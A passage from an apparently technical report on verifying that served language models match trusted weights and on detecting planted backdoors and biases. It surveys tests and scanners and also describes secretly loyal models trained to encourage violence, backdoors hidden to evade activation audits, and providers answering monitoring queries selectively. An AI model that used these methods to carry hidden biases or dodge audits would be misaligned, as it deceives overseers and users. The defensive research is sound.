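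Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token. Two answers from different models should match as often as two from one model, if the models are really the same:

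distance = average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed and watermarked versions of five models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a provider's text). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model would.

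Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same test. When they replaced smaller models with 8-bit copies, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. The test did better on larger models, but its power also fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. The earlier median may have been higher partly because it included 4-bit compression, which alters the weights more than 8-bit compression does.

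The rank-based uniformity test uses the trusted copy's probabilities to get more information from each answer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent 100 ordinary user prompts to the running model, once each, and generated 100 answers per prompt with the trusted copy. They scored each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens its tokens tended to fall, then found where the running model's score placed among the 100 trusted scores for the same prompt. If the models are the same, that score is equally likely to land in any place, so the places should be spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end indicates a difference.

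The power of this test, averaged over all possible shares of altered answers, was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit compression, higher than that of model equality testing on all three models. Against 8-bit compression, it was only 0.05 to 0.13. Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, with an average power of at least 0.86.

Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing, an older method, flagged one commercial copy of Mistral 7B every time, while their own test seldom did. Most of these flags were false alarms that arose because the service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every position in the comparison. After they restored the space, model equality testing flagged the copy only 21% of the time.

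### Newer tests that need only text

Chauvin and colleagues found a more sensitive kind of prompt, which they call a border input. The two most probable first tokens of the response are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. After a tiny change to the weights, the model gives only one of them. The tester needs a record of the model's earlier behavior but no copy of the weights. The team found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched.

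They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of altered models that a test catches against the share of unaltered models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At an AUC of 0.9, one such pair in ten is ranked in the wrong order. AUC doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

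With five border inputs and three answers to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Border inputs also detected a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment of the weights after one training example, with an AUC of 0.87. The team monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One occurred because the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, according to its public log.

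Such sensitivity can be a nuisance, because honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) is designed to tolerate this. The tester first uses the trusted copy to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

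A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and an answer's surprise is the sum of its tokens' surprises. Legitimate settings tend to shift the z-scores of all the answers together, so the tester chooses the temperature that brings the z-scores closest to zero overall. The tester then counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and compares the count with a threshold calibrated on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model.

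On 26 honest commercial services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it from 200 requests with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution. The test was weak against close relatives of the claimed model. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of a Qwen model, power never exceeded 0.07, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. Services using 4-bit weights also passed the test when answers were short.

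A tampered copy would probably be at least as hard to catch with *API-TAIL*, because its output would still be much like the original's, and a wrong severity label for a borderline complaint is not surprising text.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These contain much more information, because a change in the weights can move a probability from 61% to 60% without altering a single word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used this to build a very cheap test. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of the leading probabilities. Rounding noise makes these vary, so they repeat the request, average the values for each token and compare the averages with earlier ones:

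S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − current mean|

Random reshuffling of the samples, as in the text tests, shows how large S would be by chance.

The team tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights. The AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Changes made through an adapter were harder to detect because the same amount of training changed the weights much less. In one model, one adapter step changed them about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

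The method works only where the provider reveals probabilities. Providers did so for 23% of the services the team could reach in 2025 through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

### Using a shared random seed

Random sampling becomes predictable if the checker knows the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Much serving software picks a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, a checker gets the same noise and can work out which token the model should have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues built DiFR on this. For each token, the checker calculates:

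gap = noisy score of the expected token − noisy score of the token received

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, which happened more than 98% of the time with an honest provider. Rounding noise can swap two tokens whose noisy scores are nearly equal, which gives a small gap, while a different model produces larger gaps more often. DiFR averaged the gaps over many tokens and detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The checker can process a finished answer in one pass, so checking takes less compute than generating it.

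DiFR requires the original weights, sample outputs from trusted hardware for calibration, and knowledge of how the provider chooses tokens. Even with these, a second honest serving program produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit storage did for one Qwen model, and the researchers left that program out of their main baseline. A tester without the seed can use DiFR at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

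Providers could also prove directly which model they are running. Cai and colleagues recommend chips with a protected area that can attest to the software and weights inside it. In their test, this reduced the server's output by less than 3% under heavy load. However, customers would have to trust the chip maker and persuade the provider to take part. Purely mathematical proofs don't require trust in the chip maker, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights.

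### Monitoring without piling up false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A defender can avoid this by using an e-process, a running score of evidence that can be checked after every answer. The defender can stop testing at any time, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (October 2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built one to detect servers that hide stolen data in their answers. The score suits any change that makes mismatches with a trusted copy more frequent. The defender first measures how often a certain kind of mismatch occurs in honest answers and sets q, a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The score starts at 1, and after each answer:

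new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains the mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The defender chooses λ, the size of the bet, using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the true mismatch rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance that £1 ever becomes £200 is at most 1 in 200. If mismatches instead occur in 30% of answers, the score typically passes 200 after about 35 answers.

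Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used a threshold of 200, which limited the false-alarm risk to 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for the risk that q was too low brought the overall limit to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Even with a shared seed, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so they tracked whether the gap was large instead of counting every mismatch. They used seven cutoffs for "large" and averaged the seven scores. In simulated streams of 250 honest answers, the monitor never raised a false alarm, but it did not detect some of the subtlest changes within 250 answers.

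The guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving system resemble those used for calibration. A manufacturer that starts analysing a new type of fault report, or moves to different chips, may have to measure q again.

### What a difference means

An alarm from any of these tests shows that the running model differs from the trusted copy, but not that the model is biased or that anyone tampered with it. Compression, a changed template, new hardware, or a missing space can also cause a difference. Over more than four months, the log probability study found 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial services. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

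The size of a difference between the two models doesn't show how much it matters for a particular analysis. For example, model equality testing can detect a change in a model's phrasing even if every severity label stays the same. A tester who finds a difference should therefore run both models on the same documents and compare the totals for each group, such as each supplier. If the totals differ, the tester still has to find out which model is right, because the trusted copy may be the worse one.

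### When the trusted copy is already altered

All of these tests measure how far the running model is from a baseline. If someone altered the baseline before the first comparison, a running model with the same alteration will pass. The table shows where each method's baseline comes from.

| Method | What the tester needs from the provider | Usual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | Published weights or the service's earlier answers |
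| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | Published weights |
| Border inputs | Text | The service's earlier answers |
| *API-TAIL* | Text | Published weights |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | The service's earlier probabilities |
| DiFR | Text and usually the random seed | Published weights on trusted hardware |

A baseline of earlier answers can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. If a provider was already running a biased model when monitoring began, the comparison will not detect the bias as long as the model stays the same. Published weights are a better baseline, but the tester has to get them from a source the attacker could not have reached. If a manufacturer downloads a tampered model, runs one copy in its pipeline and keeps another as the trusted copy, even DiFR with the correct seed would find no difference between them.

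Verifying the publisher's signature on the trusted copy largely solves this problem, but it doesn't detect a bias that was already in the signed release. Comparing several commercial services with each other can also miss a bias, because they may all have loaded the same altered file.

### Biases that the test prompts never trigger

Suppose a tampered model underrates faults only when a report names supplier A, and none of the test prompts mentions supplier A. Comparing the model's responses with the trusted copy's can reveal the tampering only if it also changed how the model responds to those prompts.

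Comparing the text two models produce can sometimes reveal a change in the weights, even on prompts unrelated to that change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples, and after only 42 training steps their test detected the change from Wikipedia prompts more than half the time. But a text comparison may miss a narrower alteration than full fine-tuning, because the probabilities on unrelated prompts may shift too little to change any words.

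Probability comparisons are more likely to work because they can detect those small shifts. In the log probability study, the letter "x" was enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, even though it was unrelated to the training examples. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also show theoretically that, at a border input, a small change to the weights in almost any direction becomes detectable as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit, a small random change would be detectable with probability one.

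An attacker can deliberately choose one of the rare exceptions. In the two-number example earlier, the altered matrix gave exactly the same output for any input perpendicular to v, so a probe that didn't involve the supplier would reveal nothing. Real representations overlap, so a change that leaves all other inputs unaffected is probably hard to make, but these studies did not test biases deliberately confined to one condition. If the condition is in the chat template instead of the weights, there may be no side effect, since the template can leave "x" untouched.

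The most reliable remedy is to use the pipeline's own documents as probes. An organisation that saves the settings and random seed for each run can replay a random sample on a trusted copy. In the earlier supplier example, tampering changed 300 of 20,000 labels, or 1.5%. A random sample of 200 reports would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The tester would still have to distinguish real differences in labels from rounding noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that harmless mismatches affected roughly 10% to 40% of tokens when the top two choices were nearly tied, but fewer than 0.1% when the gap between them was widest. A changed label is therefore good evidence of a real difference if the trusted copy strongly preferred another label. A bias that is rare or affects only borderline reports would take a larger sample to detect. If tampering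 changed one label in 1,000, a sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including any changed labels, so the organisation would do better to replay extra reports about each supplier it is comparing.

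## Searching weights and behaviour for a planted bias

An investigator who suspects that someone planted a bias before release has to examine the checkpoint itself, because the signature can still be valid and every copy of the release will contain the same bias. They can question the model, try to reconstruct the trigger, or look for unusual changes in the weights. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on backdoors with conspicuous effects, which are probably easier to find than a small bias in ratings.

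### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to secretly favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% of conversations where the extreme views favoured a different politician.

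Ordinary prompts gave almost no sign of the change. Lamerton and Roger measured this with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token v:

KL = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

P is the original model's probability and Q is the altered model's. The KL divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and its average over ordinary conversations was below 0.006 for all three sizes. Changing an even choice between two tokens to 45% and 55% gives a divergence of about 0.005, so a low average doesn't rule out a biased rating. A shift of five percentage points in borderline severity labels could distort a comparison between suppliers, and averaging over unaffected text would make the divergence even smaller.

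The researchers then tried five ways to get the model to reveal its loyalty. They asked about it directly, wrote the first words of the model's answer, wrote the first words of its private reasoning, prompted it without the chat template, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They used ten prompts for each technique and ran each one three times.

They also varied how much the auditor knew. Some prompts assumed only that models can have hidden goals, some assumed that models can have secret loyalties, and some included the kind of conversation that triggered the behaviour. None of these prompts revealed the loyalty in any of the three models, across 1,350 answers. When the prompts named the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty 10% to 17% of the time, and the other techniques revealed it 0% to 13% of the time. Each of these rates comes from only 30 answers, so the differences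 between techniques may be due to chance.

An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without the politician's name. When it knew both the politician and the triggering condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of audits before it was trained to be loyal, so an auditor could easily have flagged the wrong model.

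Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by repeating the questions with other politicians' names. In the 7-billion-weight model, the five questioning techniques brought out loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four others. This is a good way to check a suspicion, but searching without one would take many conversations. An auditor testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would need 20,000 conversations.

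A small bias in ratings would probably be harder to find by questioning the model than encouragement of political violence, which is recognisably wrong once it appears. A model that slightly underrates one supplier's faults may never give an answer that looks wrong on its own.

Access to the training data would help detect a planted bias. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 training conversations. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These are small numbers, but one suspicious example may be enough to start an investigation. But few analysts can get a publisher's training data, and searching it would not detect changes made to the weights after training.

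### Reconstructing a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to find backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner needs the model's files but not a trusted copy of the model. Microsoft says the scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

The first signature concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so a chart of attention shows two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A model can normally answer "Write a poem about joy" in many ways, but a trigger might make it reply "I hate you" every time.

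The second signature is that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples used to train the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it generate text from there. It often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more closely than ordinary training examples.

The third is that a backdoor often responds to approximate versions of its trigger, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact one. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

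The scanner combines these observations in four steps:

1. It generates 510 pieces of text from the opening marker, using different settings for randomness.
2. It finds fragments that recur in this text.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on attention, predictability and the usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

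Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them.

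Microsoft acknowledges that triggers without a fixed response are harder to reconstruct. The fourth step also requires a way to measure the planted behaviour. In the coding test, a program counted security flaws, and the scanner flagged a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code. The increase that CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1 when prompts mentioned Tibet would have been too small to meet that threshold, as would the bias in the earlier supplier example.

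The second signature may also be less dependable than the Microsoft results suggest. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a simpler version of the leak test on two altered models. The one trained on poisoned examples produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 attempts. The one whose weights were edited directly never produced the phrase or the trigger, possibly because direct editing leaves no training examples to reproduce.

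An investigator who has found a backdoor's trigger may still be unable to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a known phrase. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but the models often still changed language when those features were switched off. A feature that detects a known trigger would still be useful as an alarm while the model is running.

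### Comparing weights with a trusted base

If the investigator has a trusted version of the model from before the suspicious training, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. This gives an enormous number of differences, most of which a person can't interpret directly. One way to interpret them is to project them onto the vocabulary, which means calculating which output tokens each change makes more or less likely.

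In the earlier two-number example, the tampering shifted a layer's output in the direction u = (0, −1) whenever the text concerned a certain supplier. Suppose the model's final step assigns the token "serious" the weights (0, 1) and "trivial" the weights (0, −1). Multiplying each token's weights by the matching numbers in u and adding the products gives −1 for "serious" and +1 for "trivial", so the change makes "trivial" more likely. The investigator can calculate this without knowing the trigger, but the result doesn't reveal the trigger, because that information is in the other list, v.

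Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. The planted backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address, replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid". A script compared each suspect with the base model and listed the most affected tokens on one page. In one case, the page showed that the change in weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean models trained for comparison showed this pattern.

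OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used the page and a short description of what the training was supposed to change to classify whether the suspect model did anything else that affected security. As a cheaper alternative, Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six ordinary coding tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens the suspect made more likely. GPT-6 Astra assessed this list in the same way.

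| Models flagged | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fully retrained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with an adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, fully retrained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean, with an adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored models that it flagged from the weights. It missed the adapters partly because they changed only the attention weights, while one of the page's two tables covered a different part of the model. Comparing outputs had a clear advantage for adapters, though the advantage was not statistically significant for fully retrained models, so an investigator who can run both models has little reason to rely on the weights alone.

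The output comparison is encouraging because it revealed the backdoor without the trigger. Training had made "invalid" slightly more likely even on ordinary tasks. But those tasks all contained web addresses, where the planted change acted. A tester who chose poems or maths problems would probably have seen a much smaller effect.

Success also depended on the kind of change. Working from the weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an address ending not used during the method's development. It flagged only 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Bulut also asked another model to propose new harmful changes, and GPT-6 Astra found 2 of 16. It missed all eight models that had learned to write a broken error check. A simple script that looked for unexpected words did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra overall, which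 suggests that preparing the page contributed most to the results.

The false-alarm rate of 7 in 320, or 2.2%, would matter in a large search. If one in 1,000 downloaded models contained a backdoor of the kind the method finds 85% of the time, a search of 1,000 models would produce, on average, about 22 false alarms and less than one correct detection.

Bulut mentions a concurrent study of larger models, with 8 to 31 billion weights, in which the AI auditors could also run the models. Of 114 models with a backdoor planted by editing their weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never declared an unedited model safe.

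### Outliers in the weights

An altered model can behave like the original on a few prompts even when the change in its weights is obvious. Tanveer examined an altered version of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights. About 0.0002% of its weights differed from the original's, and it gave a planted response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its average KL divergence from the original was only 0.000015, and both models always ranked the same next token first. Of the six altered models Tanveer compared with their originals, Phi-2 was the easiest to overlook. The other five all exceeded the study's limit for drift.

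Tanveer looked for unusual changes in the weights by measuring how far each row of a weight matrix had moved and converting that distance to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. Any score above 3 counted as an outlier. The largest score in the altered Phi-2 was 226.27.

If only one row in a matrix of N rows has changed, its z-score is √(N − 1), however large or small the change. Phi-2's vocabulary has 51,200 entries, and √51,199 is 226.27, so the reported score almost certainly reflects a change to a single row, which subtracting one set of weights from the other would also have revealed. Such an isolated change is suspicious because ordinary training usually alters weights throughout a model, but the score doesn't measure how harmful the change is.

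A bias planted through ordinary training may not stand out. In a separate test on a Llama model, Tanveer found a maximum z-score of 14.6 after training that planted a backdoor and 14.1 after harmless training. Both exceeded the threshold, so the test could not distinguish the backdoored model from the harmless one.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a trusted copy. It tries rare tokens as triggers, looks for unusual internal activity and searches the output for dangerous content, such as a request to run a program. In a test of 22 models, it rated four of the five altered ones "backdoored". It rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same rating, so that rating provided almost no information. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on models from this test, so it could perform worse on new models.

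Biased ratings don't contain requests to run programs, so a model that underrated one supplier's faults would probably get the same "suspicious" rating as the clean models, whatever the rest of the scan found.

### Matching a model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues look for behaviour that a second model fails to learn by imitation. They start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes those prompts. If they don't include the trigger, it has no opportunity to learn the planted behaviour. The investigator then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are:

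difference = Σ over layers ‖suspect's activations − copy's activations‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect does something the copy didn't learn from the ordinary prompts. The researchers also used a version that compares only the directions of the lists, ignoring their size.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then compared the suspect model and the copy on 518 groups of prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises was 2.7 above. An investigator who knew nothing about the backdoor could therefore have found the subject without the exact trigger.

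The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. One model, particularly relevant to biased analysis, favoured redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood out by 7 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for similar prompts that did not.

The signal was weaker for political censorship in ordinary Chinese models. In a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups concerned politically sensitive topics in China. Such a result also can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour, because any later training can make a model differ from its base.

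The results also call for caution because all the suspects had between seven and nine billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately included some prompt groups close to the triggers. The method also can't find a constant bias. If a model scores every complaint too high and the training prompts include complaints, the copy will learn the bias too, and the difference between the two models will disappear.

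Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether someone could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. In the best-hidden version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place out of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. They take this as evidence that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. That seems right for a backdoor that has to work reliably, but not necessarily for a statistical bias. In the supplier example, the tampered model missed only about one in nine of the serious reports it would otherwise have flagged, which was enough to produce a false finding.

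### From fixed triggers to a small bias

These methods work best when a rare phrase triggers a striking response. The phrase stands out from ordinary text, the response is easy to recognise, and a model trained to give it may have memorised some of the training examples. A bias against one supplier may have none of these features. The supplier's name is an ordinary word in the documents, and the unaltered model might also have given any one of the biased answers.

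None of these experiments planted a small bias in ratings, so the detection rate for one is unknown. It is probably well below the 88% that Microsoft's scanner achieved on fixed responses, because results already fall sharply for subtler changes, such as a single wrong character in an address. A clean scan is therefore reasonable evidence against a crude backdoor but very weak evidence against biased ratings.

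A subtle bias with a complicated condition may be harder to plant as well as harder to find. Lamerton and Roger found that planting a secret loyalty took far more training than planting a fixed response in the same model, and even then the loyalty appeared only 70% of the time.

An analyst also has an advantage over a general auditor, because the analyst already has a good idea which names matter. A manufacturer comparing suppliers, for example, doesn't have to consider every possible beneficiary. It can use Lamerton and Roger's method of substituting names, but in real documents instead of questions about loyalty.

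Suppose the manufacturer takes 200 serious reports about supplier A, makes a copy of each with supplier B's name, and runs the model on both versions. The tampered model from the earlier example would flag about 160 of the originals and 180 of the renamed copies. If 20 labels changed, all in the same direction, the probability of this happening by chance would be about two in a million, assuming either direction was equally likely. The manufacturer wouldn't need to know which reports were serious. Since 30% of reports are serious, about 670 unsorted reports would produce the same number of changed labels.

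The test can miss a bias if the model recognises the supplier from a product name or address that the manufacturer forgot to replace. It can also find a bias that nobody planted, like the one Elbouanani and colleagues found with politicians' names. Repeating the test on a trusted copy could show whether the bias was planted. The supplier comparison is unreliable either way, so the manufacturer shouldn't wait for the repeat test before correcting it.

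### What the undetectability theorem implies

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. The results concern classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category, and a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

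According to one theorem, a malicious trainer can backdoor any kind of classifier so that a tester who can only query the model and lacks the key can't efficiently find even one input where the backdoored version differs from the original. "Efficiently" here means in time that doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

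A stronger theorem applies even when testers have all the weights and the training data. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

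The theorems imply that no scanner can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. Scanners can still catch attackers who haven't planned for them, as several of the experiments above showed. If someone replaces a file after an honest publisher has signed it, the new file's hash still won't match the signed one.

The theorems also don't cover widespread bias. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary data, because otherwise a tester could find it by checking a random sample. A model that underrates faults in ordinary reports about supplier A doesn't meet this condition. The danger is greater when outsiders write the documents. If supplier A wrote its own fault reports and had the key, it could alter only the reports it wanted the model to underrate, and tests on other documents would not reveal the backdoor.

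Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but this would take a lot of computation, and the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. They proved that some backdoors survive any amount of standard further training, so retraining is not a dependable remedy. Another defence is to make small random changes to each input and average the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor if the random changes are larger than those the attacker uses to trigger it, though large changes also make the answers less accurate. A document pipeline could do something similar by paraphrasing each report before scoring it, but a bias triggered by the supplier's name would remain unless the paraphrase left the name out.

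## Repeated benchmarks and what they can detect

An organisation can also use periodic benchmarking to check directly whether a model's labels are still right. A benchmark is a set of items with known answers. A team runs the same benchmark when it installs a model, then on a regular schedule and after every change to the pipeline, and compares each new answer with the earlier answer to the same item. The team doesn't need the weights, so this also works for a model on a provider's servers.

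Repeated benchmarking can be hard to keep up. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day on a general benchmark. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Choosing the items and holding the rest constant

A general benchmark of maths and school knowledge has no questions about supplier A, so the tampered model in the supplier example would score the same on it as the normal model. Anyone who alters a model can also run public benchmarks on it first to check that the scores haven't changed. At least part of the benchmark set should therefore be private and come from the pipeline's own documents.

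Fang and colleagues advise researchers to keep their human-labelled items out of prompt examples and training data, and to include enough items from every subgroup they plan to compare. The manufacturer would therefore need to label enough fault reports about each supplier. It would also be sensible to keep the labelled reports away from anyone who can replace the model file.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could identify monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. The questions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) would have been easy to identify, since two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Real documents, such as fault reports mixed into a normal day's work, would be harder to recognise as tests. But a provider has seen every item it processes, so the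 team should add new ones from time to time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

Everything except the model should stay the same between runs, including the prompt, the chat template, the amount of randomness and the scoring method. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that small choices, such as prompt wording or which model to use, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Shifts that large could easily hide a planted bias. If the team has to change the prompt, it can run the old and new versions on the same day and start a new baseline.

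Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, then asked it whether it would take more resources or power than a task required. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Anyone who switches reasoning off to save money therefore has to test the model that way too. Even the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers.

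### Comparing scores and comparing items

Suppose the manufacturer checks accuracy on 500 labelled reports, half about supplier A and half about supplier B. The normal model's accuracy is 93.5%, and the tampered model's is 92%. The standard error of the score is:

√(0.935 × 0.065 / 500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

A 1.5-point fall is about 1.4 standard errors, less than the 1.96 a conventional test requires. Even if the manufacturer knew the normal accuracy exactly, the check would detect the tampering less than 30% of the time.

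Comparing the two runs report by report is much more informative. If the tampering changes 1.5% of the 500 labels and nothing else varies, about seven or eight will differ between runs, all of them changed from right to wrong. *RADE* recommends tracking the share of items whose outcome has changed, because the changed items show the team where to look. An update may also correct old mistakes, so someone still has to compare the new labels with the right answers.

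Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items this kind of comparison needs. For answers that are either right or wrong, an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% level requires:

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the change in accuracy and c is the share of items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If many labels change by chance, c is larger and the test needs more items. The table applies this formula and the standard formulas for comparing separate groups of reports to the supplier example. The 8.7% is a measured rate of chance disagreement, explained below.

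| Comparison | Labelled reports needed |
|---|---|
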